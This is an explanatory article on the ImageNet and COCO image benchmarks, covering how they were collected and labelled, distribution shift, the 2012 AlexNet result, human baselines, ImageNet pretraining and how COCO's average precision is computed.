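# ImageNet and COCO: how two image benchmarks shaped computer vision, its measures of uncertainty, and what they can show about safety

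## What are ImageNet and COCO, and how were they made?

ImageNet and COCO are two public collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition systems. A group at Princeton University presented ImageNet in 2009. It groups photographs under nouns such as "whippet" and "sailboat". Researchers at Microsoft and several universities followed with COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, in 2014. Paid workers outlined people, dogs, cars and other common objects in its photographs of everyday scenes.

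Researchers use both collections as benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. A model here is a program that turns a picture into a label or a set of outlines. Researchers train it by adjusting its many internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples.

The ImageNet contest took its format from PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC), which began in 2005 and paired a public dataset with a yearly competition and workshop. The 2012 edition of VOC had 20 classes and 21,738 images. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the ImageNet contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, write that VOC inspired much of their design.

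"ImageNet" can mean the full image collection or the data used in its yearly contest. The full collection had grown to 14,197,122 images under 21,841 nouns by August 2014. The contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 nouns at a time. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the contest's 2012 classification data, also called ImageNet-1k. A neural network won the 2012 contest on these images by a wide margin, and much of the research since then has continued to use them.

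### Naming, boxing and outlining

Together, the two datasets pose three tasks. In classification, a model outputs a class name for the whole picture. In detection, it outputs a class name and a rectangular box for every object from the listed classes. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver centred at position (20, 25), 50 pixels wide and 30 pixels high.

Segmentation marks the exact pixels of objects instead of drawing boxes around them. In semantic segmentation, a model marks all the pixels that show sheep without separating one sheep from another. In instance segmentation, which COCO adopted, each sheep gets its own outline. Segmentation can be much more precise than boxes, since even a tight box around a body with outstretched limbs may contain mostly background.

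### What a held-out test measures

A benchmark comes in parts. The model learns from the training set. Its developers use the validation set to choose between versions and settings. They should use the test set only to measure the result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. The ImageNet organisers enforced it by keeping the test labels to themselves: entrants ran their models on the unlabelled test pictures and sent the predictions to a server. (They did publish the 2010 test labels afterwards.)

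The trick relies on elementary statistics. Suppose each test picture x and its label y are drawn independently from some process P, and call the model f. The test error is the share of the n test pictures for which f(x) ≠ y. On average over possible test sets, this share equals the probability that f gets the next draw from P wrong. With 100,000 test pictures and a true error of 20%, the measured error has a standard deviation from random sampling of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100,000), or about 0.13 percentage points.

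The argument needs two conditions. First, the developers must have settled on f without consulting the test pictures, which is harder to meet when thousands of teams tune their models against one test set for years. Second, the pictures of interest must come from P, which is narrower than "photographs of dogs". P depends on which search engines the builders queried, in which years and languages, and what instructions they gave to the people who checked the results. If the pictures met in use come from another process Q, the calculation gives no figure for the error on Q, however large n is. *Datasets* therefore treats a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%", which leaves out the distribution, as neither true nor false.

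### Three ways for the pictures to change

Researchers call a difference between P and Q a distribution shift. We can split P into two factors: the frequency of each class, p(y), and how pictures within each class look, p(x | y). A shift can then take three forms.

- The appearance changes: p(x | y) is different, while the classes and their frequencies stay as they were. An early collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had such a shift built in. Two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits, and five hundred high-school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST, the standard digit benchmark, got rid of the shift by shuffling the two groups together.
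- The class frequencies change: p(y) is different, while a whippet still looks like a whippet. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation pictures for every class, and about 120 of its classes are dog breeds, so roughly one picture in eight shows a dog. Hardly any real stream of photographs looks like that. If nothing else has changed, the remedy is arithmetic. Write a(y) for the model's accuracy on class y and q(y) for the new frequencies, and the new accuracy is the sum of q(y) × a(y) over all classes.
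- New classes appear: y is not on the list at all. Only three classes in ImageNet-1k are kinds of person, namely scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Given a portrait of a nurse, an ordinary classifier still outputs one of its 1,000 names. Here a(y) is zero by construction, and no reweighting can help.

Real changes tend to combine all three. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies which found that most of the contest's images come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them do worse on pictures from elsewhere. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the stove may look different, some utensils may be far more common, and others may not belong to any class on the list.

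### From a noun to a labelled photograph

The process P behind ImageNet had three steps. The first was to take a list of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets ("car" and "automobile" share one) and arranges the sets in a tree, so that a husky is a working dog and a working dog is a dog. WordNet has around 80,000 noun sets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) aimed to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, or about 50 million in all. Their first release covered 5,247 sets with 3.2 million pictures, in twelve branches of the tree such as mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit.

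They then collected candidate images by entering each noun and its synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so they added more queries. For "whippet" they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidates per noun on average. Only about 10% of search results at the time showed the right thing, which would leave around a thousand good pictures per noun, about as many as they had planned for.

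Deng and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to separate the good tenth of the pictures from the rest. According to *Datasets*, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually took part. Each worker saw a definition of one noun, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and marked every picture that contained the object. The instructions were to select pictures regardless of clutter, how many objects were in view, or whether objects were partly hidden.

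Several workers voted on each picture, and harder nouns needed more votes. For each noun, the builders first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures, then used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to be correct given its votes. A single yes meant an 85% chance for "cat" but 69% for "Burmese cat". With three votes in favour and none against, the figures were 99% and 90%. Workers then voted on the remaining candidates until each picture reached a preset level of confidence. For some nouns, no picture won a majority.

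The builders had an independent group of people check the pictures for 80 nouns at each depth of the tree, and the group found 99.7% of them correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found 5 errors, the same rate. Both checks show only that the named object is in the picture, and the name may not be the best or only one that fits.

### The search query decides the label

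Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that each picture's label was the noun used in the search that found it. Workers could confirm that label or reject the picture. They were not asked to name what the picture showed, could not replace the label with a better one, and did not know what the other classes were.

The label of an ImageNet-1k image can depend on which search found it. For example, the dataset has one class for a spiked helmet ("pickelhaube") and another for "military uniform", and a photograph of a soldier could contain both. If the photograph turned up in a search for the helmet, workers would confirm that it contains one, and "pickelhaube" would become the single correct answer. If it turned up in a search for the uniform, they would confirm "military uniform" just as readily. Under a rule that accepts only one answer,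 a model that outputs "military uniform" is wrong if the image is labeled "pickelhaube".

The arrangement also lets the search engine's errors into the labels. ImageNet-1k distinguishes 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who knows little about dogs, and who sees one breed's description above a grid of small brown terriers, will probably accept most of them. In such cases the label depends mainly on how good the image search was. The builders had no obvious alternative at this scale, since nobody can choose sensibly among 1,000 names for each of a million pictures.

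### The thousand classes

For the contest, the organisers picked 1,000 nouns from the tree so that no class contained another. A list with "husky" in it, for example, could not also have "dog". In 2010 they drew the nouns at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, partly to drop classes such as "New Zealand beach" that nobody can draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether models could make fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds in the final list, while *Datasets* counts 118.

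The training pictures came from the existing ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers collected new pictures by the same method and split them at random, so the validation and test pictures are exchangeable in the strict statistical sense. The training and test pictures were collected separately, so the assumption that a single process P produced both is a close approximation.

ImageNet also took nouns from WordNet that nobody should use to label a photograph of a person. Yang and colleagues judged 1,593 of the full collection's 2,832 person categories potentially offensive, and ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 person categories. The removal did not affect the 1,000 contest classes.

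### COCO: ordinary scenes, every object outlined

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, call a view iconic when it shows an object in profile, unobstructed, near the centre of a tidy photograph, as the top results of a search for "bike" do. They suspected that recognition systems did fairly well on iconic views but badly on others, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car. They could not test this properly with existing benchmarks, because more than 60% of the pictures in both PASCAL VOC and ImageNet's detection data contained objects of a single category. They also wanted scenes in which the surroundings help to identify small or ambiguous objects, and they wanted exact outlines of the objects. VOC had boxes around over 27,000 objects but outlines for only about 7,000 of them, and ImageNet had boxes but no outlines.

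COCO's creators chose categories that a four-year-old would recognise. The candidates came from VOC's classes, from lists of frequent words, and from children aged 4 to 8 who named everything they could see around them. They voted on the 272 candidates and kept 91. The 2014 release has only 80 because they didn't outline objects in the other 11. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous; mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were too ambiguous; plates and desks were too easy to confuse with bowls and dining tables; and blenders and hair brushes were too rare.

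To find pictures that were not iconic, COCO's creators searched Flickr, a site where amateurs share photographs, for pairs of objects. A search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, while "dog + car" returns a scene, usually with several other things in it. COCO averages 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects per picture, compared with fewer than 2 categories and at most about 3 objects in VOC and in ImageNet's detection data. Only 10% of COCO's pictures contain a single category.

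Annotation ran in three stages, again on Mechanical Turk:

1. Workers marked which categories were present. To avoid 91 questions per picture, the interface grouped the categories into 11 families, so that a worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and the rest at once. Eight workers saw each picture, and one mention was enough for a category to count.
2. Eight workers per picture placed a cross on every object of a given category, up to ten each.
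3. One worker traced each object's outline. Workers first had to pass a training task, which about a third of them managed. Three to five others then judged each outline, and rejected ones went back into the queue.

COCO's first stage reversed ImageNet's voting rule. ImageNet required a convincing majority to accept a label, which keeps wrong labels out but doesn't catch objects that workers weren't asked about. COCO accepted any single mention and left later stages to remove the mistakes, because a detector that finds a real but unlabelled dog would otherwise lose points for it. If each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, the probability that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. This assumes that workers miss things independently, which is optimistic for objects that are hard to see, such as a spoon in deep shadow. The whole effort took over 70,000 hours, most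 of it spent on tracing. Where more than 10 to 15 objects of one category crowd together, as in a truckload of bananas, workers marked the rest as a single region, which the scoring ignores.

Lin and colleagues tested their suspicion about iconic views with an older type of detector that does not use a neural network. They trained one copy on VOC and another on COCO, then ran both on pictures from each dataset, using the 20 classes the datasets share. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

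| | Tested on VOC | Tested on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on VOC | 29.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained on COCO | 26.8 | 19.1 |

The detector trained on VOC scored 12.7 points lower on COCO's pictures than on VOC's. The detector trained on COCO (second row) scored only 2.2 points higher than it on COCO's pictures. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from COCO's scenes being harder for any detector of this type, and only a small part from training on the wrong kind of picture. This division is rough, because the COCO detector learned from a sample of the data and Lin and colleagues expected more data and better methods to help. Either cause can lower a score when the pictures change, and the two call for different remedies.

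### Checking the counts

Published figures for the two datasets differ from one source to the next, mostly because they refer to different releases. These are the splits that matter for reading results:

| Release | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest, 2010 | 1,261,406 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 (ImageNet-1k) | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| COCO, 2014 | 82,783 | 40,504 | 40,775 |
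| COCO, 2017 | 118,287 | 5,000 | 40,670 |

The 150,000 photographs mentioned in the organisers' announcement, ImageNet (2012), make up that year's validation and test sets together, not just the test set.

Lin and colleagues report that COCO has 2.5 million objects in 328,000 pictures, while COCO's website lists 1.5 million objects in 330,000 pictures, of which over 200,000 have labels. The 2.5 million figure covers all 91 planned categories, and the 1.5 million figure presumably covers only the 80 that the team released.

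The 2017 figures come from Voxel51's *coco-2017*, a documentation page for a dataset-viewing tool, which describes the release as the same pictures in a different split. The totals are consistent with this, since training and validation together contain 123,287 pictures in both years. At least 35,504 of the 40,504 validation pictures from 2014 must therefore be in the 2017 training set, so a detector trained on the 2017 split cannot be fairly scored on the 2014 validation set.

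## What did the 2012 result show, and what did it change?

In October 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet contest released that year's scores. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had entered a neural network in the classification task under the team name SuperVision. The network, now known as AlexNet, made over a third fewer mistakes than the best rival.

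A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and passes on the sum of the results. Six teams entered the classification task, which was scored by top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose label was not among the model's five guesses. The organisers' results page, ImageNet (2012), lists these scores for the teams' best entries.

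| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra ImageNet pictures | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with the supplied pictures only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford VGG | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | 34.5% |

Both of SuperVision's error rates are cited, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison because that entry used only the training data that every team had. That entry made 9,750 fewer mistakes than ISI's on the 100,000 test pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test pictures to estimate how much the error rates could vary by chance, and got 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0–16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7–26.7% for ISI.

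The other five teams all built on a technique called Fisher vectors, which the 2011 winner had also used, with an error of 25.8%. The best of the five had a slightly higher error in 2012. The 2012 class list had more dog breeds and was probably harder, so this is weak evidence that the technique had stopped improving, but its error was certainly not approaching 16%.

### Scoring one picture

Suppose a test picture shows a cluttered desk and its label is "mouse", meaning the computer kind. A model's top five guesses, in order, are "desk", "computer keyboard", "mouse", "monitor" and "notebook". The third guess matches the label, so the picture is scored as correct under the top-5 rule but as a mistake under the top-1 rule, where only the first guess counts. If "mouse" had come sixth, the picture would have been scored as a mistake under both rules, even if the first five guesses all named objects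 in the picture.

Let C be a picture's label and c₁ to c₅ the model's five guesses. Let d(c, C) be 0 if c matches C and 1 if it doesn't. The error on a picture is the smallest of the five values d(cⱼ, C), and the top-5 error rate is the average of these errors over all test pictures.

ImageNet's stated reason for allowing five guesses is to avoid penalising a model for naming an object that is in the picture but not in the label. The rule is also lenient when a picture shows only one object. A model that recognised terriers but picked five of the 24 breeds at random would be right on about one terrier in five. A single copy of AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% with five guesses and 40.7% with one.

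In 2010 and 2011 the organisers computed top-1 error alongside top-5 error, as well as a score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers kept only top-5 error, which was the simplest.

### How the other entries worked

Oxford's entry is a good example of the older approach, which ran in three stages.

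1. The program cut each picture into many small overlapping patches and described each patch by a short list of numbers. One kind of description, SIFT, records which way the brightness changes within the patch. Another records its colours. Researchers had designed both by hand.
2. It then combined the patch descriptions into one Fisher vector. For this the team had first sorted patches from many pictures into 1,024 overlapping clusters, each with a centre and a spread. For a new picture, the program calculated how the centres and spreads would have to shift to fit that picture's patches better. The list of shifts, about 135,000 numbers long, was the Fisher vector. The program made one for SIFT and one for colour, and joined them.
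3. A linear classifier multiplied each number in the result by a weight, added everything up, and so gave the picture a score for each class. The classes with the highest scores became the guesses.

Only the third stage learned from the labels. If the patch descriptions left out something that distinguishes a Kelpie from other dogs, more labelled training data could not recover it.

### From pixels to 1,000 probabilities

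AlexNet learned all its stages from the labelled pictures. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe eight layers of weights, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights per kernel and about 35,000 in all. A single unit connected to every pixel of the 224 × 224 picture would need 150,528 weights. The layer needs so few because its kernels are small and reused at every position. This works if an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears, which is mostly true of photographs.

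After training, the first-layer kernels responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour, similar to what SIFT and the colour descriptions were designed to capture. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The last layer produces a score z for each of the 1,000 classes, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

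With 60 million weights, the network could overfit, meaning that it could memorise peculiarities of its 1.2 million training pictures instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to reduce overfitting. The first was data augmentation, in which they cropped each training picture at random positions, mirrored it and shifted its colours slightly. The second was dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on another particular unit being present.

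Training speed was the other obstacle. Units in older networks usually passed their sum through a curve such as tanh, which flattens for large inputs, and training slows where the curve is flat. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x) and doesn't flatten for positive inputs. The team also split the network across two graphics processors (GPUs) because it didn't fit in one GPU's 3 gigabytes of memory. Training took five to six days.

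### Which parts deserve the credit?

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices by changing one at a time. The table gives the resulting drop in error, in percentage points.

| Choice | Compared with | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network on two GPUs | About half as many kernels, on one GPU | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Damping a unit when its neighbours respond strongly | No damping | 1.4 | 1.2 |
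| Summarising overlapping neighbourhoods of units | Separate neighbourhoods | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour shifts in training | No colour shifts | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of a test picture | No averaging | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Keeping all the middle layers | Removing any one of them | about 2 | not given |
| Averaging five networks | One network | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The paper gives no figure for how much ReLU or dropout, the two parts that later accounts mention most, improved accuracy. It lists its design choices in order of estimated importance and puts ReLU first, but the evidence is a speed test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, where a small network with ReLU reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh. The paper reports "substantial overfitting" when either dropout or random cropping was left out, but gives no numbers. The two-GPU figure measures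 the benefit of a larger network, which needed the second GPU to fit into memory.

The effect of each choice in the table is much smaller than the 8-point gap between one AlexNet and ISI's entry, and the drops can't simply be added up because each was measured with the other parts in place. Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because ISI also combined several classifiers. The choice of 1,000 classes doesn't explain it either. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, the network's top-5 error was 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published alternative.

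*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has no experiment that trains AlexNet on a much smaller share of ImageNet, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the amount of data. The winners thought a great deal of it did. In a prologue and epilogue to a later reprint, they point out that researchers had known how to train layered networks since the 1980s but had lacked the labelled data and computing power. They call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". They also recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

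The 2012 result was strong evidence that recognising objects in photographs doesn't require hand-designed features. It was weaker evidence that any particular part of AlexNet's design mattered, and later networks dropped several of those parts.

### The field switches over

The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined and 24 in 2013 alone. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of the 2013 teams used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. The winning top-5 error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it reached 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

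Detection changed more slowly. The 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. In 2014 the winning average precision almost doubled, from 22.6 to 43.9. Part of that gain came from additional training data, which Russakovsky and colleagues estimate added about 1 to 4 points at each step. For comparison, the Amsterdam team's new method scored nearly 6 points higher than its old one on the same data.

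### Where the human figure of 5.1% comes from

With errors falling this fast, the organisers wanted to know how well a person would do. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page where a person saw a test picture next to the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each, and chose five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which classes existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first.

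The first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, at roughly one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same pictures. The second annotator practised on 100 pictures and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that sample.

The quoted "human-level" figure is therefore the score of one well-practised person. With 1,500 pictures, sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. On the 204 pictures that two annotators labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

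The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. About two-thirds of the annotator's came from confusing similar species and breeds, overlooking a class on the list, or having seen too few examples of a class. The test rewards knowledge of 120 dog breeds, which most people lack and rarely need. Failing to make out a small or thin object, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes and none of the annotator's. Another 13% of GoogLeNet's involved photographs with colour or contrast filters.

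*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) claimed the first published result below 5.1%, but warned that this did not mean machine vision outperforms human vision at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, a network from later in 2015, with the first such result.

### Two hundred submissions

The server that scored predictions against the secret test labels stayed open between contests. The organisers allowed only two submissions a week to keep anyone from tuning a model to the test pictures.

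In June 2015 the ImageNet organisers announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. The organisers asked the team not to use the server for twelve months, and Baidu apologised.

A rough calculation shows why the number of submissions matters. At a true error of 5%, the measured error on 100,000 pictures has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submits 200 equally good, unrelated models and reports the best result, the reported error will be about 0.19 points too low on average (the best of 200 random draws is about 2.75 standard deviations better than the mean). Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so luck alone would probably have helped Baidu less than that. However, the leading teams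 were then only a few tenths of a point apart, and a team that also uses the scores to choose its next settings is using the test set as a validation set.

### Reusing the weights

After 2012, most researchers who used ImageNet did so for tasks outside its contest, such as recognising tumours or road signs, for which they had far fewer labelled pictures. They took a network that someone had already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to their task, a method known as pretraining and fine-tuning.

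To adapt AlexNet to a new task with 20 classes, a researcher removes its last layer, which connects 4,096 units to 1,000 classes through about 4.1 million weights. The researcher then attaches a new layer with 4,096 × 20 = 81,920 weights, set at random. The other 56 million or so weights start at their ImageNet values. Training continues on the new pictures, usually in smaller steps so that the old weights change only gradually. A variant called linear probing takes less computation because it keeps the old weights fixed and trains only the new layer. For detection, the researcher also adds parts that propose and adjust boxes.

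The method works because much of what a network learns on ImageNet, such as how to pick out edges and textures, is useful for other pictures. SuperVision's 15.3% entry had already used a version of it. The team first trained two of the entry's seven networks on the full ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned them on the contest's 1,000 classes.

### Do detectors need ImageNet?

By 2018 most detectors started from ImageNet weights, and many researchers believed that training one from random weights ("from scratch") was impractical. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár tested this on COCO with Mask R-CNN, a standard detector that also outlines objects. They replaced a component that works badly when a GPU can hold only a few large pictures at a time, and they trained for longer.

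After 180,000 training steps, a common length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector had an average precision of 40.3, compared with 36.8 for the detector trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. A larger network showed the same pattern. Earlier comparisons had stopped too soon, while the detector trained from scratch was still learning what the other had learned in pretraining.

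Tripling the number of steps for training from scratch is fair because the pretrained detector has already had its own long training. Typical pretraining goes through 1.28 million ImageNet pictures 100 times. Pretraining plus the short COCO schedule processes about 9.5 trillion pixels, and the long schedule from scratch processes about 9.1 trillion, since detectors work on much larger pictures. Anyone who downloads pretrained weights still saves most of that work.

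Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO training images. For each smaller set, they chose training settings that suited the pretrained detector and used the same settings for the detector trained from scratch.

| COCO training pictures | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
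| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch breaks down somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 pictures. Settings chosen to suit it raised the last figure only to 5.4. It also fell short on PASCAL VOC, the older benchmark, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 for pre-training, even though VOC supplied 15,000 training pictures. He and colleagues suspect that VOC's pictures contain too few objects, at 2.3 each compared with about 7 in COCO. The totals are consistent with this, since VOC's 15,000 pictures hold roughly 35,000 objects, which falls between the about 70,000 in 10,000 COCO pictures and the about 25,000 in 3,500.

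For detection with plenty of labelled data, ImageNet pretraining saved time but did little for the final accuracy. It seemed to hurt slightly when scoring required precisely placed boxes, perhaps because ImageNet's labels contain nothing about position. It made a large difference with a few thousand pictures or fewer, and many specialised datasets are that small. Researchers still pretrain on ImageNet. For example, *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) proposes a network modelled on the fly's visual system, trains it on ImageNet and then reuses the weights for images of X-rays and skin diseases.

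### ImageNet accuracy in 2026

Researchers now mostly report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. The public labels make this convenient, but no server limits how often researchers check their results.

Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, accuracy has risen steadily, but the gains have become smaller. *MAPS* (2026) lists accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a 2022 convolutional network, all ready-made models from a widely used software library. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer, a newer type of network that divides the picture into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. The best earlier results it cites for comparable models are 85.4% and 85.5%.

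Models that also learn from other pictures score higher. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% by linear probing, which it describes as a record for that method. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten current models, and the best of them, EVA-02, scores 91.3%. That score may not be the overall record, and it leaves out 1,886 pictures in which the team found no object from the 1,000 classes. EVA-02's accuracy on all 50,000 pictures is between 87.9% and 91.7%, depending on how it did on those 1,886.

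General-purpose AI models that accept both text and images did worse in the same comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%, though label errors account for some of the shortfall. A model can be far more capable overall and still match ImageNet's labels less often than a specialized model.

Volkov and colleagues nevertheless find that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. One reason is the long record of earlier results. Another is that the training set is fixed and, by current standards, small enough for many groups to train on from scratch, so they can compare a new design with an old one on identical data. For example, the larger version of the fly-inspired network reached 66.3%. Its developers used the same software to train ResNet-18, a small network from 2015, which reached 69.3%. The fly-inspired network had a third as many weights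 but needed about four times as much computation per picture. Neither accuracy is remarkable in 2026, but the comparison lets other researchers weigh the new design's smaller size against its lower accuracy and extra computation.

*ViT-5* goes further and treats its ImageNet gains as strong evidence of a better general-purpose network. This assumes that networks would rank similarly on other pictures.

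## How does COCO score a detector, and what does the score ignore?

An ImageNet classifier outputs the same number of guesses for every picture, so scoring it takes little more than counting. A detector can output any number of boxes. Each comes with a class name and a confidence, a number meant to express how likely the box is to be right. Scoring a detector requires deciding how closely a box must fit an object and how to weigh missed objects against false alarms.

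COCO's main score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. Papers usually multiply it by 100, as does *coco evaluation* in Detectron2, a widely used detection toolkit. Lin and colleagues didn't define AP in their paper on the dataset because the scoring server wasn't ready. Two of them, Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin, wrote the scoring program in 2015. The rules below come from a near-copy of that program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code.

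### When does a box count as right?

The program measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box P and the true box T share, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T)

A perfect box has an IoU of 1, and a box that misses the object entirely has an IoU of 0. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82.

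If a predicted box matches the true box except for a sideways shift by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s). Requiring an IoU of 0.50 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, 0.75 allows a seventh, and 0.95 allows 1/39, which is about half a pixel on a spoon 20 pixels wide.

Given an IoU threshold, the program decides which boxes are right as follows.

1. It takes one picture and one class at a time, and sorts the boxes by confidence, highest first.
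2. It assigns each box in turn to the true object that it fits best, among those that no earlier box has taken. The IoU must reach the threshold.
3. A box with an object counts as right, and a box without one as a false alarm. Any object left over at the end is a miss.

Each object can be matched to only one box, so a second box around the same dog counts as a false alarm even if it fits perfectly. Many detectors therefore end with a step called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, discards others that overlap it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next remaining box (Chakrabarty, 2026, *YOLO26*).

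### From boxes to one number

The program then pools a class's boxes from all the pictures and sorts them by confidence again. Working down this list, it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of all true objects found so far, at every rank.

For example, a detector might draw five boxes for a class with three true objects. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, wrong, right, wrong and right at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

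| Rank | Box | Precision | Recall | Best precision from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | right | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Precision rises and falls along the list. The program smooths it by replacing each value with the highest precision at that rank or any later one. The last column shows the result, which researchers call interpolated precision.

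AP is the average of this column over 101 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each level, the program takes the value from the first rank where recall reaches that level. The first box covers the 34 levels from 0 to 0.33, with a precision of 1. The third covers the 33 levels from 0.34 to 0.66, with a precision of 2/3, and the fifth covers the remaining 34, with a precision of 0.6. The AP is (34 × 1 + 33 × 2/3 + 34 × 0.6) / 101, or about 0.756.

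Suppose the fifth box has an IoU of 0.62. It counts as correct at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.75, so at 0.75 the detector misses the third object. Precision is then zero at the last 34 recall levels, and AP falls to (34 + 22) / 101, or about 0.554.

COCO repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. If the other two correct boxes fit almost perfectly, the detector in the example scores 0.756 at three thresholds and 0.554 at the other seven, which average 0.615. The final score is the mean of these averages over the 80 classes. "AP" alone refers to this final score, while AP50 and AP75 are the scores at the 0.50 and 0.75 thresholds.

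Three more rules affect the result:

- The program also computes separate scores for small objects (up to 32 × 32 pixels in area), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones.
- A box that matches a crowd region, such as the rest of a truckload of bananas, counts as neither right nor wrong.
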